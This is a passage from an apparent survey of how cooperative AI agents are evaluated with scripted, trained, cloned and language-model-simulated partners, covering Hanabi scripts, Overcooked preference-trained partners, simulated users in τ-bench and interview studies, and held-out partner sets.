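| Script | What sets it apart | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Remembers hints about its own cards but not the hints its partner has received | Copy of an earlier script by Hirotaka Osawa |
| Outer | Also remembers what its partner has been told | Copy of another of Osawa's scripts |
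| Cautious | Never risks a life, discards at random if it knows of no useless card | Human play |
| IGGI | Same as Cautious, but discards its oldest card | Change to make it predictable |
| Piers | Same as IGGI, but takes some risks | Human play and attempts to raise the score |
| Van den Bergh | Takes risks, and discards cards that are certainly useless before giving hints | Outline from human play, details from a search for high scores |
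| Flawed | Gives random hints and plays cards recklessly | Deliberate weakness |
| SmartBot | Tracks what is publicly known about every player's cards | Hand-coded conventions |

The difference between Internal and Outer shows how much a script gains by remembering the hints its partner has received. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) credits Osawa with the first Hanabi programs, the best of which avoided redundant hints. Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt Internal and Outer and had each play 100 two-player games with a copy of itself. Internal averaged 10.1 points and Outer averaged 13.8.

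Piers takes two kinds of risk, and only while the team has more than one life. During the game, it plays a card that is at least 60 per cent likely to be playable. Once the deck is empty, it plays the card most likely to be playable, however low the odds, as Walton-Rivers and colleagues say people do at the end of a game. When fewer than four tokens are left and there is no useful card to hint about, it tells its partner which card is safe to throw away.

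These rules come from human play only in a loose sense. Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe Cautious as derived from human play, but they cite no recorded games, and they thank colleagues for playing regularly with them. For Van den Bergh, people supplied an outline of four tasks: play a card that is likely enough to be playable, discard one that is likely enough to be useless, give a hint, or discard something else. The details came from a search, which Walton-Rivers and colleagues call a genetic algorithm and Canaan and colleagues describe as an exhaustive test of 48 combinations of four hint rules, four discard rules and three thresholds for playing a card. In both accounts, the search selected for high scores, and nobody fitted the 60 per cent threshold to the risks that people take.

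Flawed is more reckless than its rules suggest. It plays any card with at least a 25 per cent chance of being playable, and at the start of a two-player game even an unknown card usually meets this threshold, because 30 per cent of the deck consists of 1s. It therefore almost always opens by playing a card blind, which loses a life about 70 per cent of the time. An ego agent can limit the damage by giving it enough information to play well. Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested a search program that had a copy of its partner's rules and could predict its moves. Paired with Flawed, this program averaged 4.8 points, against 3.3 for IGGI, the next best. Flawed therefore tests whether an agent can adjust for a poor partner, though people may not share its particular faults.

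These scores count the cards on the table even if the team loses all its lives. Bard and colleagues score such games as zero, so scores from the two sources aren't comparable.

SmartBot is the strongest of the eight. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, surveys earlier results and lists SmartBot at 23.0 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, compared with 17.3 for Piers, although the testing conditions varied. Some programs score higher by playing even less like people. In "hat-guessing" programs, named after a logic puzzle, each hint is a code that gives every other player an instruction. Each player can see the others' cards, so it works out what the code tells them and uses that to decode its own instruction. One such program averaged 24.7 in five-player games. Bard and colleagues think people could learn the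 code but wouldn't find it intuitive. The program would be useless as a stand-in for a person who hasn't learned the code.

The scripts are also less varied than their number suggests. In *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, Jeon and Kim (2023) paired all of them except Cautious and SmartBot with one another, six scripts in total. In all 15 pairings, the team scored at least as well as its weaker member does with a copy of itself. When they paired the same scripts with agents trained by self-play, no team averaged more than 7.3 points. An ego agent that plays well with one of these scripts may play well with the others because they share so many rules.

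### Reading and predicting intentions

Walton-Rivers and colleagues' scripts take hints literally. If a person says "blue" and means "play this card", IGGI keeps the card until the available information proves it playable, or discards it once it is the oldest card in its hand. Canaan and colleagues (2018) therefore added a rule called PlayJustHinted, which plays the most promising card that the latest hints pointed out. Some versions play the card only if it has a minimum chance of being playable, or only if the hint pointed out no other card.

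They then used a genetic algorithm to arrange the rules. It started with 200 random lists and ran for 500 generations, combining and altering the lists that scored best. In one set of runs, each list's score came from games with copies of itself, and in another, from games with a fixed pool of seven scripts, including Flawed and a player that moves at random. PlayJustHinted was the first rule in 24 of the 30 best lists for playing with copies, but in only 13 of the 30 for the mixed pool. Reading intentions into hints is less useful when some partners give hints at random.

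The best lists, playing with copies of themselves in games of two to five players, averaged 18.4 points with the old rules and 19.1 with the new ones. Combining separate lists for two players and for larger groups raised the average to 19.3. Scores in the mixed pool rose only from 11.5 to 11.7, compared with a score of 11.2 for Piers.

Evolved lists are readable, but they can contain priorities that nobody chose. One list for the mixed pool begins as follows:

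1. If more than one life is left, play a card that is at least 80 per cent likely to be playable.
2. If more than one life is left, play a card that is at least 60 per cent likely to be playable.
3. Tell another player about a useful card.
4. Play a card that is certain to be playable.

Canaan and colleagues point out that the first rule is redundant. Because of the order of the rules, the script immediately plays any card that is certain to be playable when it has two or three lives left. With one life left, the first two rules no longer apply, so the script gives a hint before playing such a card.

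For giving hints, Canaan and colleagues tried two new rules. The first, TellUnambiguous1, chooses hints that point to as many playable cards as possible or as few unplayable ones. The second, TellUnambiguous2, estimates how the hint will change the listener's beliefs. If $p_i(h)$ is the probability that the listener would assign to card $i$ being playable after hint $h$, the rule chooses the hint with the highest value of

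$$V(h) = w_1 \sum_{i\ \text{playable}} p_i(h) \;-\; w_2 \sum_{i\ \text{unplayable}} p_i(h).$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much the script values encouraging a good play and avoiding a bad one. In the example with the red and blue 1s, assume that the partner's other three cards are unplayable. With both weights set to 1, "1" has a value of −0.17 and "blue" −0.83, so the rule chooses "1", the hint that could lose the team a life. It makes the same choice for any positive weights. The formula is reasonable, but it assumes a listener who counts cards and never considers why the speaker chose that hint. TellUnambiguous2 did worse than the simpler rule in the evolved lists, and this assumption may be one reason.

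Markus Eger, Chris Martens and Marcela Alfaro Córdoba tackled this problem in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017). Their agents use a model of the other player to simulate the effect of each possible hint, and choose the one most likely to lead to the move they want. The quality of the hints therefore depends on how accurate the model is. The approach draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe how cooperative speakers choose what to say and so let listeners infer more than the words state. If the model assumes that the listener plays cards that a hint singles out, the agent will choose "blue" in the example.

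In experiments from 2020, Canaan and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a variety of partners instead of a single strong one. They described each script by how often it gave a hint when it could, and by how much information it had about the cards it played. The second measure reflects their impression that inexperienced players play only cards they know everything about, while experienced players will play cards they know less about. The algorithm built scripts from a stock of 135 rules, divided the possible combinations of the two measures into 400 cells, and kept the highest-scoring script it found for each cell. In each of three runs, it filled about 310 cells. These scripts averaged about 10 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the best averaged about 20. Someone writing a partner can use such a grid to pick one that hints often or takes risks, but the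 experiments did not measure where human players would fall on it.

### What happened when people played with the scripts

Eger and colleagues' agent averaged 14.99 points in two-player games with people. Canaan and colleagues list its score with a copy of itself as 17.1, but Siu and colleagues list 12.6, so it is unclear whether people did better or worse than a copy would have. A later agent based on the same theory of conversation also averaged about 15 with people. The two projects, which together tested hundreds of participants, show that people can play a reasonable game with such agents, but neither compared a rule-based agent with a learned one.

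In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, a reinforcement-learning agent whose training discourages arbitrary conventions. The order varied, and the participants did not know which agent was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. Of the eight questions that compared the agents directly, only the one on mental workload showed no clear difference.

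This preference had little to do with scores. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. A participant complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Experienced players have expectations about what a hint means, and Other-Play may have violated them more often.

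With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a real difference in scores. It also tested just one agent of each type, so it couldn't show that people prefer hand-written rules in general, and later evidence suggests they don't. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) collected ratings of a wider range of Hanabi agents from 241 people. Agents trained by off-belief learning, another method for avoiding arbitrary conventions, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and people preferred them to rule-based agents.

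In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students each play two games with another person, two with the scripted agent Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. On a six-point scale of how cooperative a partner seemed, the human averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On the item closest to predictability, the human and Piers both averaged 3.7, and Rainbow 2.3. The students found out whether a partner was human after playing but before rating it. This could have affected the small gap between Piers and the human, but it can't explain the large gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were artificial. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, which is poor preparation for playing with people, so the result is not evidence against learned agents in general.

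These ratings are evidence that people can follow what a rule-based partner is doing, but they don't show that people play by the same rules. Someone who enjoys playing with Piers might never risk a card on a 60 per cent chance of success. Testing whether people play by a script's rules requires comparing the moves that a person and the script make in the same positions.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, a hybrid of a script and a learned agent. Cyclone scores each possible move on 12 hand-chosen factors, such as whether the move plays a card that a hint singled out, and adds up the scores using learned weights. Several minor advantages can therefore outweigh a major one, which can't happen in an ordered list of rules. In a contest where 21 people each played with seven agents, Cyclone won with an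 average of 16.5 points, about four more than an off-belief agent.

The contest version had trained with a more human-like version, whose weights Kantack had fitted to 376 of the author's own decisions. The human-like version chose the same move as Kantack in 64 per cent of those positions. Agreement could well be lower in new positions, because the weights were fitted to these decisions, which all came from one player. The fitted weights also put no penalty on hints that single out an unplayable card, while the contest version penalised them heavily, so Kantack apparently did not follow this convention consistently despite having written it into the agent.

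## Training, cloning or prompting a partner instead of scripting it

Kantack chose Cyclone's factors by hand but fitted the weights of its human-like version to recorded decisions. An evaluator can automate more of the work by setting a partner's reward and training it with reinforcement learning, training a program to copy recorded players, or giving a language model a description of a person to imitate. All three methods avoid the work of writing rules, but the evaluator gives up some control over what the partner does.

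### Partners trained on a private reward

Yu and colleagues train partners in what they call a hidden-utility game. Two players share a kitchen. One has the policy $\pi_a$ and tries to maximise the task reward $R_t$, the game's ordinary score. The other has the policy $\pi_w$ and tries to maximise a private reward $R_w$, which only it can see. If $J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R)$ is the expected total of a reward $R$ when the two play together, training looks for a pair of policies that satisfies

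$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \ge J(\pi_a, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_w) \ge J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w \mid R_w)$$

for every alternative $\pi_a$ and $\pi_w$. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The player with the private reward is the preference-trained partner. Yu and colleagues used these partners to train their own agent, but an evaluator can use them as test partners too.

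In practice the private reward is a weighted sum of game events,

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ happened when the players took actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$. For the three kitchens that serve only onion soup, Yu and colleagues drew each weight at random from a short list.

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the crate | −10, 0, 10 |
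| Taking a dish from the rack | 0, 10 |
| Taking a ready soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion into a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own score | 0, 1 |

These lists allow 216 combinations, half of which give no weight to the game's score. A partner with a weight of 10 on dishes and zero on everything else should keep taking dishes and putting them down to free its hands, much like the *Dish Everywhere* script.

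#### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy that gives each action a probability in each state, there is some private reward for which that policy is the partner's half of an equilibrium.

The result is easiest to see for a script that never acts at random. If the partner earns one point whenever it takes the action the script would take, and nothing otherwise, then always following the script earns the most points possible, whatever the other player does. The other player then adopts its best response to the script, and neither has a reason to change.

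For policies that involve chance, the proof adds a bonus for randomness to the partner's objective. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choice, a measure that is zero for a certain choice and highest when all options are equally likely. With the other player's policy held fixed, the partner's best policy then satisfies $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect after taking action $a$. The proof works backwards from the policy to values of $Q$ that would produce it, and from those to a reward. Many rewards qualify, and the simplest is

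$$R_w(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a player goes for an onion with probability 0.75 and a dish otherwise. The reward is −0.29 for choosing the onion and −1.39 for choosing the dish. With the bonus included, a partner that follows this policy averages exactly zero, one that always goes for onions averages −0.29, and one that chooses either with equal probability averages −0.14. This formula requires every action to have a nonzero probability, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative, but the one-point reward works for deterministic scripts.

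Both rewards only restate the policy, so anyone who could write them down could have written the script instead. Private rewards are appealing in practice because a few event weights might describe a person's tastes, but the lemma doesn't cover rewards of that restricted form. For example, no weighting of the events in the table can produce a cook who always walks clockwise around the kitchen, because none of the events records direction.

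The lemma also covers only fixed policies. A preference-trained partner can react to the ego agent's position, which is part of the state, but its habits stay the same throughout the game. A person who wants tomato soup may give up after seeing the agent put onions in every pot, or may start guarding one of the pots. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to people who are consistent and don't adapt. They prove that, for any population of such people, some distribution of private rewards would prepare an agent for them almost perfectly, but their proof builds this distribution from the population's actual policies, which an evaluator doesn't know.

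#### A safer set of rewards

Random weights can produce partners that no evaluator would want. For Distant Tomato, the possible weights include 10 points for a "catastrophic placement", which means adding an ingredient that makes a pot of soup worthless. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the rewards. They keep the game's score $r$ in every partner's reward and add preferences for only a few events:

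$$r_w(s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad |w_k| \le 20, \quad \text{at most three } w_k \neq 0.$$

They also discard any partner that can't complete a single delivery with a teammate trained specifically for it.

As an example, take six of their events in this order: taking an onion, taking a dish, picking up a soup, putting an ingredient into a pot, delivering a soup and standing still. One permitted set of weights is

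$$w = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 10,\ -20,\ 0).$$

| What happens | Game score | Private weight | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner puts an onion into a pot | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| The ego agent delivers a soup | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The partner delivers a soup | 20 | −20 | 0 |

This partner should fill pots and leave the serving to the ego agent. If the ego agent doesn't serve, the pots fill up and the partner can't add any more onions. The partner then gains by emptying a pot, which makes room for three more onions worth 30 points. It might deliver the soup itself or leave it on a counter for the ego agent. In the same situation, *Onion Placement*, the most similar script, would wander about the kitchen. The weights set the partner's rewards, but the author has to watch some games to find out how it behaves.

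That resourcefulness is the best argument for training. The partner learns how to get past the ego agent and what to do when its preferred job is unavailable, behaviours that took much of the work in writing a script. Training also produces a teammate that has learned to play with the partner, and this teammate's score gives the evaluator a benchmark for the ego agent. Moving to another game requires a new list of events instead of a new program. Wang and colleagues did this for a football simulation with three attackers, where the weights apply to passes, catches and shots.

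Training partners this way takes computing time and risks making the test circular. Yu and colleagues trained each partner for 10 million timesteps, equivalent to 25,000 games, and name computation as a major limitation. Their agent had trained with preference-trained partners, and the *ZSC-Eval* benchmark tests agents with partners of the same general kind. The agent ranked first in 48 per cent of the benchmark's comparisons, more often than any of the six other methods. That ranking may be deserved, but an evaluator can't rule out that familiar partners helped.

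#### How far the scripts lay from the trained partners

Scripts can reduce this risk if they behave differently from the partners an agent trained with. Yu and colleagues checked this by having every trained and scripted partner play with their agent and counting the events in each game. For each partner $\pi$, they found the most similar other partner and measured the difference,

$$D(\pi) = \min_{\pi' \neq \pi} \sum_k c_k\,\bigl|n_k(\pi) - n_k(\pi')\bigr|,$$

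where $n_k$ is the average number of times event $k$ occurred and $c_k$ is a scaling factor that stops common events from dominating. The table gives the average for each type of partner.

| Kitchen | Trained partners | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Distant Tomato | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Many Orders | 0.55 | 1.00 |

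In all five kitchens, the scripts were further from their nearest neighbour than the trained partners were from theirs. The average distance was nearly three times as large in Distant Tomato, but only about a fifth larger in Coordination Ring. Part of the difference may arise because the trained partners outnumbered the scripts and so were more likely to have a close neighbour. The distances are still good evidence that the scripts tested something the training had not covered, but they are no evidence that the scripts resemble people, since a partner that behaved absurdly throughout the game would also be far from every other partner.

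### Partners cloned from recorded play

Of the three alternatives, only cloning derives a partner's behaviour directly from people playing the game. Behaviour cloning treats imitation as classification. Each moment of a recorded game is one example, with the state of the kitchen as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. A neural network learns to give those actions a high probability.

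Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players online. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example). This left between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They divided the games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each, so that an ego agent could practise with one clone and be tested with the other. Because they had so little data, they gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest onion or to a pot that already held two onions, instead of the raw state of the game.

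Even these clones needed a hand-written rule. They sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three timesteps in the same position. With this rule, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. An evaluator who used them in those last two kitchens would have tested agents with an unusually poor partner.

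A clone's behaviour can be narrower than that of the people it copies for three reasons. It has learned only from situations that arose in the recordings, and one odd move can put it in a situation no recorded player faced. Discarding the weakest games also removes the weakest players, whom a deployed assistant may well meet. And one clone trained on many people blends them together. Suppose half the players always fetch onions and the other half always fetch dishes. A clone that can't remember its earlier choices will roughly match the group's average, but it will pick between the two at random on each trip. Over ten trips, it will stick to one kind of object only about once in 500 games, although every person in the recordings did so in every game.

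Yu and colleagues judged these clones too narrow, based partly on plots of how players divided up the cooking and serving. They found that the best agents scored about the same as each other with the clones in two of three kitchens, and they attribute this partly to how little the clones vary. The agents' scores differed more clearly with the team's scripted partners.

#### Hanabi partners built from 147,000 games

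More data removes some of these problems. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four Hanabi partners from games played on the website hanab.live. The players followed the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that people on the site learn and combine. The partners' networks have memory, so they can take account of how a teammate has played so far.

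Cloning alone still produced fragile partners. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, about 70 per cent of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the clone. Training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}}(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi\bigr),$$

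where $L_{\text{score}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as play improves, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The last term measures how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the clone's. It is largest when the new policy abandons moves that the clone often makes. When the researchers left this penalty out, the results were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

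| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | 101,096 | 46,525 |
| Zero scores, clone alone | 11–18% | 66–76% |
| Zero scores, after further training | 0.04–0.10% | 0.20–0.34% |
| Average score, after further training | 22.6–23.0 | 20.9–21.2 |
| Human moves predicted in unseen games | 63% | 43–44% |

The further training made the partners somewhat less like people. In two-player games, their top-ranked move matched the human move 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. Still, 63 per cent is a stronger result than Cyclone's 64, because it comes from unseen games by a whole community of players.

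These recordings also show where one group of people falls on the two measures that Canaan and colleagues used to generate varied scripts. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47 per cent of the turns when they could. On average, they knew 44 per cent of the information about the cards they played, counting colour and rank as half each. The two finished partners gave hints on 45 and 48 per cent of such turns, and knew 43 and 44 per cent of the information. These averages are close to the human ones, but two partners can't reproduce the variation among thousands of recorded games.

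The partners represent skilled players. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points, and none scored below 13. Someone who had just learned Hanabi would play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues also say that the ultimate test, having people play with these partners and with one another, has not yet been done.

#### Why the partners are not public

Anyone can download the Hanabi scripts in *JaxAHT* and train an agent on them. Dizdarević and colleagues instead keep their partners on a server to prevent researchers from fitting agents to them. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The average and median scores go on a public leaderboard. The team may train on 3,079 released games, about 2 per cent of the total.

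The challenge's results show how much an agent can gain from training with a close copy of its test partner. An agent that trained with a clone trained on the small released dataset averaged 19.4 points with the two-player partners, while one that the researchers trained in the same way with a clone of the full dataset averaged 22.6. In three-player games, the scores were 11.9 and 18.8. Part of this gain reflects better knowledge of human play, which a test should reward. But the test partners also learned from the full dataset, so these scores can't separate knowledge of people from knowledge of the partners.

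After a bad game, researchers can read the rules of a scripted partner such as IGGI, but if the partner is a neural network on somebody else's server, they can only look at its moves. Cloning also needs a lot of data. A clone trained on the 1,858 released two-player games averaged just 2.1 points with the challenge's partners, so a small laboratory that records a few hundred games of its own shouldn't expect cloning alone to produce a usable partner.

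### Language models as simulated users

Scripts and clones suit games with a few possible actions. They are much harder to make for testing an assistant that helps people through conversation, because the partner has to understand and produce ordinary language. Researchers now often prompt a language model with a persona and a goal, and have it write the user's side of the conversation. This requires no recordings or further training, and researchers can change the partner by editing a sentence in the prompt.

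#### Evidence that simulated users predict results with people

The best case for simulated users comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems that conduct research interviews. The researchers ran 15 studies with a total of 450 people, one study for each combination of five AI interviewers and three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. They then ran matching studies with simulated participants and compared the interviewers on 12 measures, including how much relevant material they drew out and how often they asked leading questions. On average, results from simulated participants correlated at 0.86 with results from people.

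These participants had much more structure than a one-line prompt provides. Each had a short demographic description and a low, medium or high setting for six traits, such as verbosity and willingness to disclose sensitive information. These traits work much like the preference weights in a script. A language model also wrote 200 memories for each participant, only six of which concerned the interview topic. When the interviewer asked a question, the program retrieved the five memories that best matched it, with random errors for participants who had a poor memory, and the model used them to answer. Three experts experienced in qualitative research rated interview excerpts for realism. They gave the simulated participants 3.5 out of 4 and the real ones 3.3, but the difference was not significant.

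The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it first appears. Ivey and colleagues set the mix of traits using surveys of participants in the same human studies whose results they then predicted. An evaluator with a new population would have to survey it first or guess. A correlation also doesn't reveal consistent errors. It could be perfect even if simulated participants always gave answers twice as long as real ones. Such an error matters little for choosing between two interviewers, but a lot for predicting how one will perform.

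#### Evidence against treating them as people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined a plainer kind of simulated user. Its retail tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test in which a customer-service agent helps someone with jobs such as returning an order. The researchers ran every task five times with a simulated user, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from zero to five out of five. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks, with about 40 people in most of the study's nine groups. The agent was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

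The simulated users were wrong in both directions. American participants succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks where simulated users had never succeeded, but only 39 per cent of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The gap averaged 15 percentage points across all the tasks. Because the errors partly cancelled out, the participants' overall success rate was 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that the selection of tasks guaranteed for simulated users. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have missed most of the problem.

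Chance could explain some of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably only difficult. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on the moderately hard tasks. The agent's success rate over the full set of retail tasks was about 68 per cent, so repeating the simulation would be more likely to raise the 60 per cent figure than to lower it to 39.

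The errors were also larger for some people than for others. Among Americans, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 51 per cent of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39 per cent. The simulated results differed from these by an average of 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52 and 33 per cent, although the smaller group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A single simulated user would not show any of this variation, for much the same reason that one clone does not show the differences between cooks.

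Simulated users also behaved differently during the conversation, using polite expressions in 39 per cent of their turns, compared with 20 per cent for people, and asking questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of failures with simulated users, but for only 24 per cent of failures with people, who more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation might focus on the agent's execution errors and neglect how it handles confused customers. Telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced some of the gaps, so better prompts can help.

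When a language model plays the user instead of a script, the agent's measured success can depend on which model is chosen. With GPT-4o still acting as the agent, its success rate was 67 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 76 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A model used in one study may also be unavailable for later ones. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench study had used, but its developer had withdrawn it.

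The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ivey and colleagues tested whether simulation could predict which of five interviewers would do better, while Seshadri and colleagues tested whether it could predict how often a single agent would succeed. Because the second study used only one agent, it can't show whether simulated users would rank several agents incorrectly. The simulated participants also differed greatly in design, and only Ivey and colleagues matched theirs to a survey of the population. The interview study gives some support for using simulated users to compare agents, but anyone doing so should still test a few of the agents with people from the intended population.

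#### A simulated person who does as instructed

Language models can also play people who act in a physical setting, which makes them more like the cooks in Overcooked. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person who wears a camera and gets advice from an AI assistant. One language model is the assistant, and another plays the person, who sees the room and chooses from 36 kinds of action, such as grabbing a cup or opening a fridge. The 120 tasks include clearing up a laboratory and cooking for guests with allergies, and the simulator automatically checks whether everything ended up where it should. The best of 12 assistants, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 42 per cent of the tasks.

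The prompt tells the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance instead of their own intentions. This person completed every task with an ideal assistant and none without an assistant, so a failure can be attributed to the assistant's advice rather than to the person's inability to act on it. But the simulated person is an extreme case. Real people would put some of the chemicals away without help, ignore advice they disliked and start on the next job before the assistant had finished talking. *InteractiveWorld* therefore measures how well an assistant directs a willing helper. To test an assistant with a stubborn helper, an evaluator would have to give the simulated person preferences, as Yu and colleagues' scripts do for cooks.

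### Rating the types of partner

Wang and colleagues summarise the choice of partner types in a table in *ZSC-Eval*. "Unseen" means the partners differ from those an agent probably trained with, and "suits deployment" means they can match the partners it will meet in use. "Adaptive agents" are agents that other researchers have trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

| Partner | Repeatable | Cost | Easy to extend | Unseen | Diverse | Suits deployment |
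|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | High | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clones | Yes | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Yes | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
| Adaptive agents | Yes | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Scripts | Yes | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |
| *ZSC-Eval*'s preference-trained partners | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

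Measurements support some of these ratings. Wang and colleagues rate self-play agents as neither unseen nor diverse because event counts showed that agents from separate training runs behaved much alike. In the same kind of comparison, the partners Wang and colleagues built varied more than clones and self-play agents did. There is also some evidence for the claim that these partners suit deployment, since tests with them in two kitchens ranked five training methods in much the same order as tests with people.

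None of these measurements included scripts, so the whole row for scripts is a judgement. Wang and colleagues give reasons for it, chiefly that rules are hard to write for complex games, but they don't report how long anyone spent writing them. They rate scripts as diverse in the table, but warn in their appendix that hand-written rules "may not meet diversity requirements". The best measurement on this point is Yu and colleagues' comparison of events, which supports "unseen" directly and "diverse" to some extent, for one set of scripts in five kitchens.

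All the cost ratings are judgements, and they depend on which resources an evaluator is short of. A preference-trained partner needs a list of events and many hours of computing, while a scripted cook like *Onion Placement* needs a programmer and almost no computing. For one game and half a dozen behaviours, scripting could easily take fewer resources, but for ten games training probably takes fewer.

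"Suits deployment" is the hardest rating to justify for a script, because it depends on how well the script's author knows the people the agent will meet.

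## Choosing a set of partners and scoring an agent against it

Even a script written by someone who knows people well plays in only one way, and an ego agent may happen to suit it. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) describes a game in which four predators chase a prey that moves at random on a grid whose edges wrap around. They catch it by blocking every square it could move to. One planning agent assumed that its three teammates would mostly ignore one another. On a five-by-five grid, it caught the prey in an average of 5.50 steps with teammates of that kind, but took 9.97 steps with teammates that made way for each other. An agent that planned correctly for the second kind took 5.92. A test with only the first kind of teammate would have missed this weakness.

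### Roles, skill levels and held-out partners

A set of partners should cover the different jobs in the game, as the three Overcooked scripts in *JaxAHT* do. For each sub-task in a new game, an author can write a partner that never does it, so the ego agent has to.

The set also needs partners of different skill. In their *ZSC-Eval* benchmark, Wang and colleagues add versions of their partners from earlier in training, chosen so that even an ideal teammate scores about half as much with them. Scripts have no earlier versions, but an author can get a similar effect by adding pauses or random actions until the best response's score halves. Skilled partners matter as much as weak ones. When Wang and colleagues split their partners at the median score, ego agents achieved a smaller share of the possible score with the better half, which a set of mediocre partners would have hidden. Wang and colleagues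 suspect that current training methods produce too few varied partners who play well.

Test partners have to stay out of tuning as well as training. Most learning methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose by trial and error. *JaxAHT* tried 140 combinations of settings for most methods in each game and picked the best using a validation set, whose partners appeared in neither training nor the final test. Scores varied widely between combinations, so a researcher who tuned with the test partners could report a large gain that would disappear with new partners.

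Test partners can be too similar to the training partners even when the agent has never played with them. Knott and colleagues trained agents with a mixture of cloned and scripted partners, then validated them with other clones and scripts. These agents earned higher average rewards in validation than agents trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the unit tests. Knott and colleagues think the rewards were higher mainly because the validation partners were the same kind of mixture as the training partners.

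A researcher with only a few scripts can keep some of the scripts' settings for testing. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a split for Overcooked. Cooks that fetch ingredients or switch between jobs are available for training, and cooks that only plate and deliver are kept for testing.

### Partners that call for different responses

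Two scripts can look different and still test the same ability. One cook might take onions from the left-hand crate and another from the right, but both need a teammate who fetches dishes and serves. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners by comparing the best response to each partner instead of the partners themselves.

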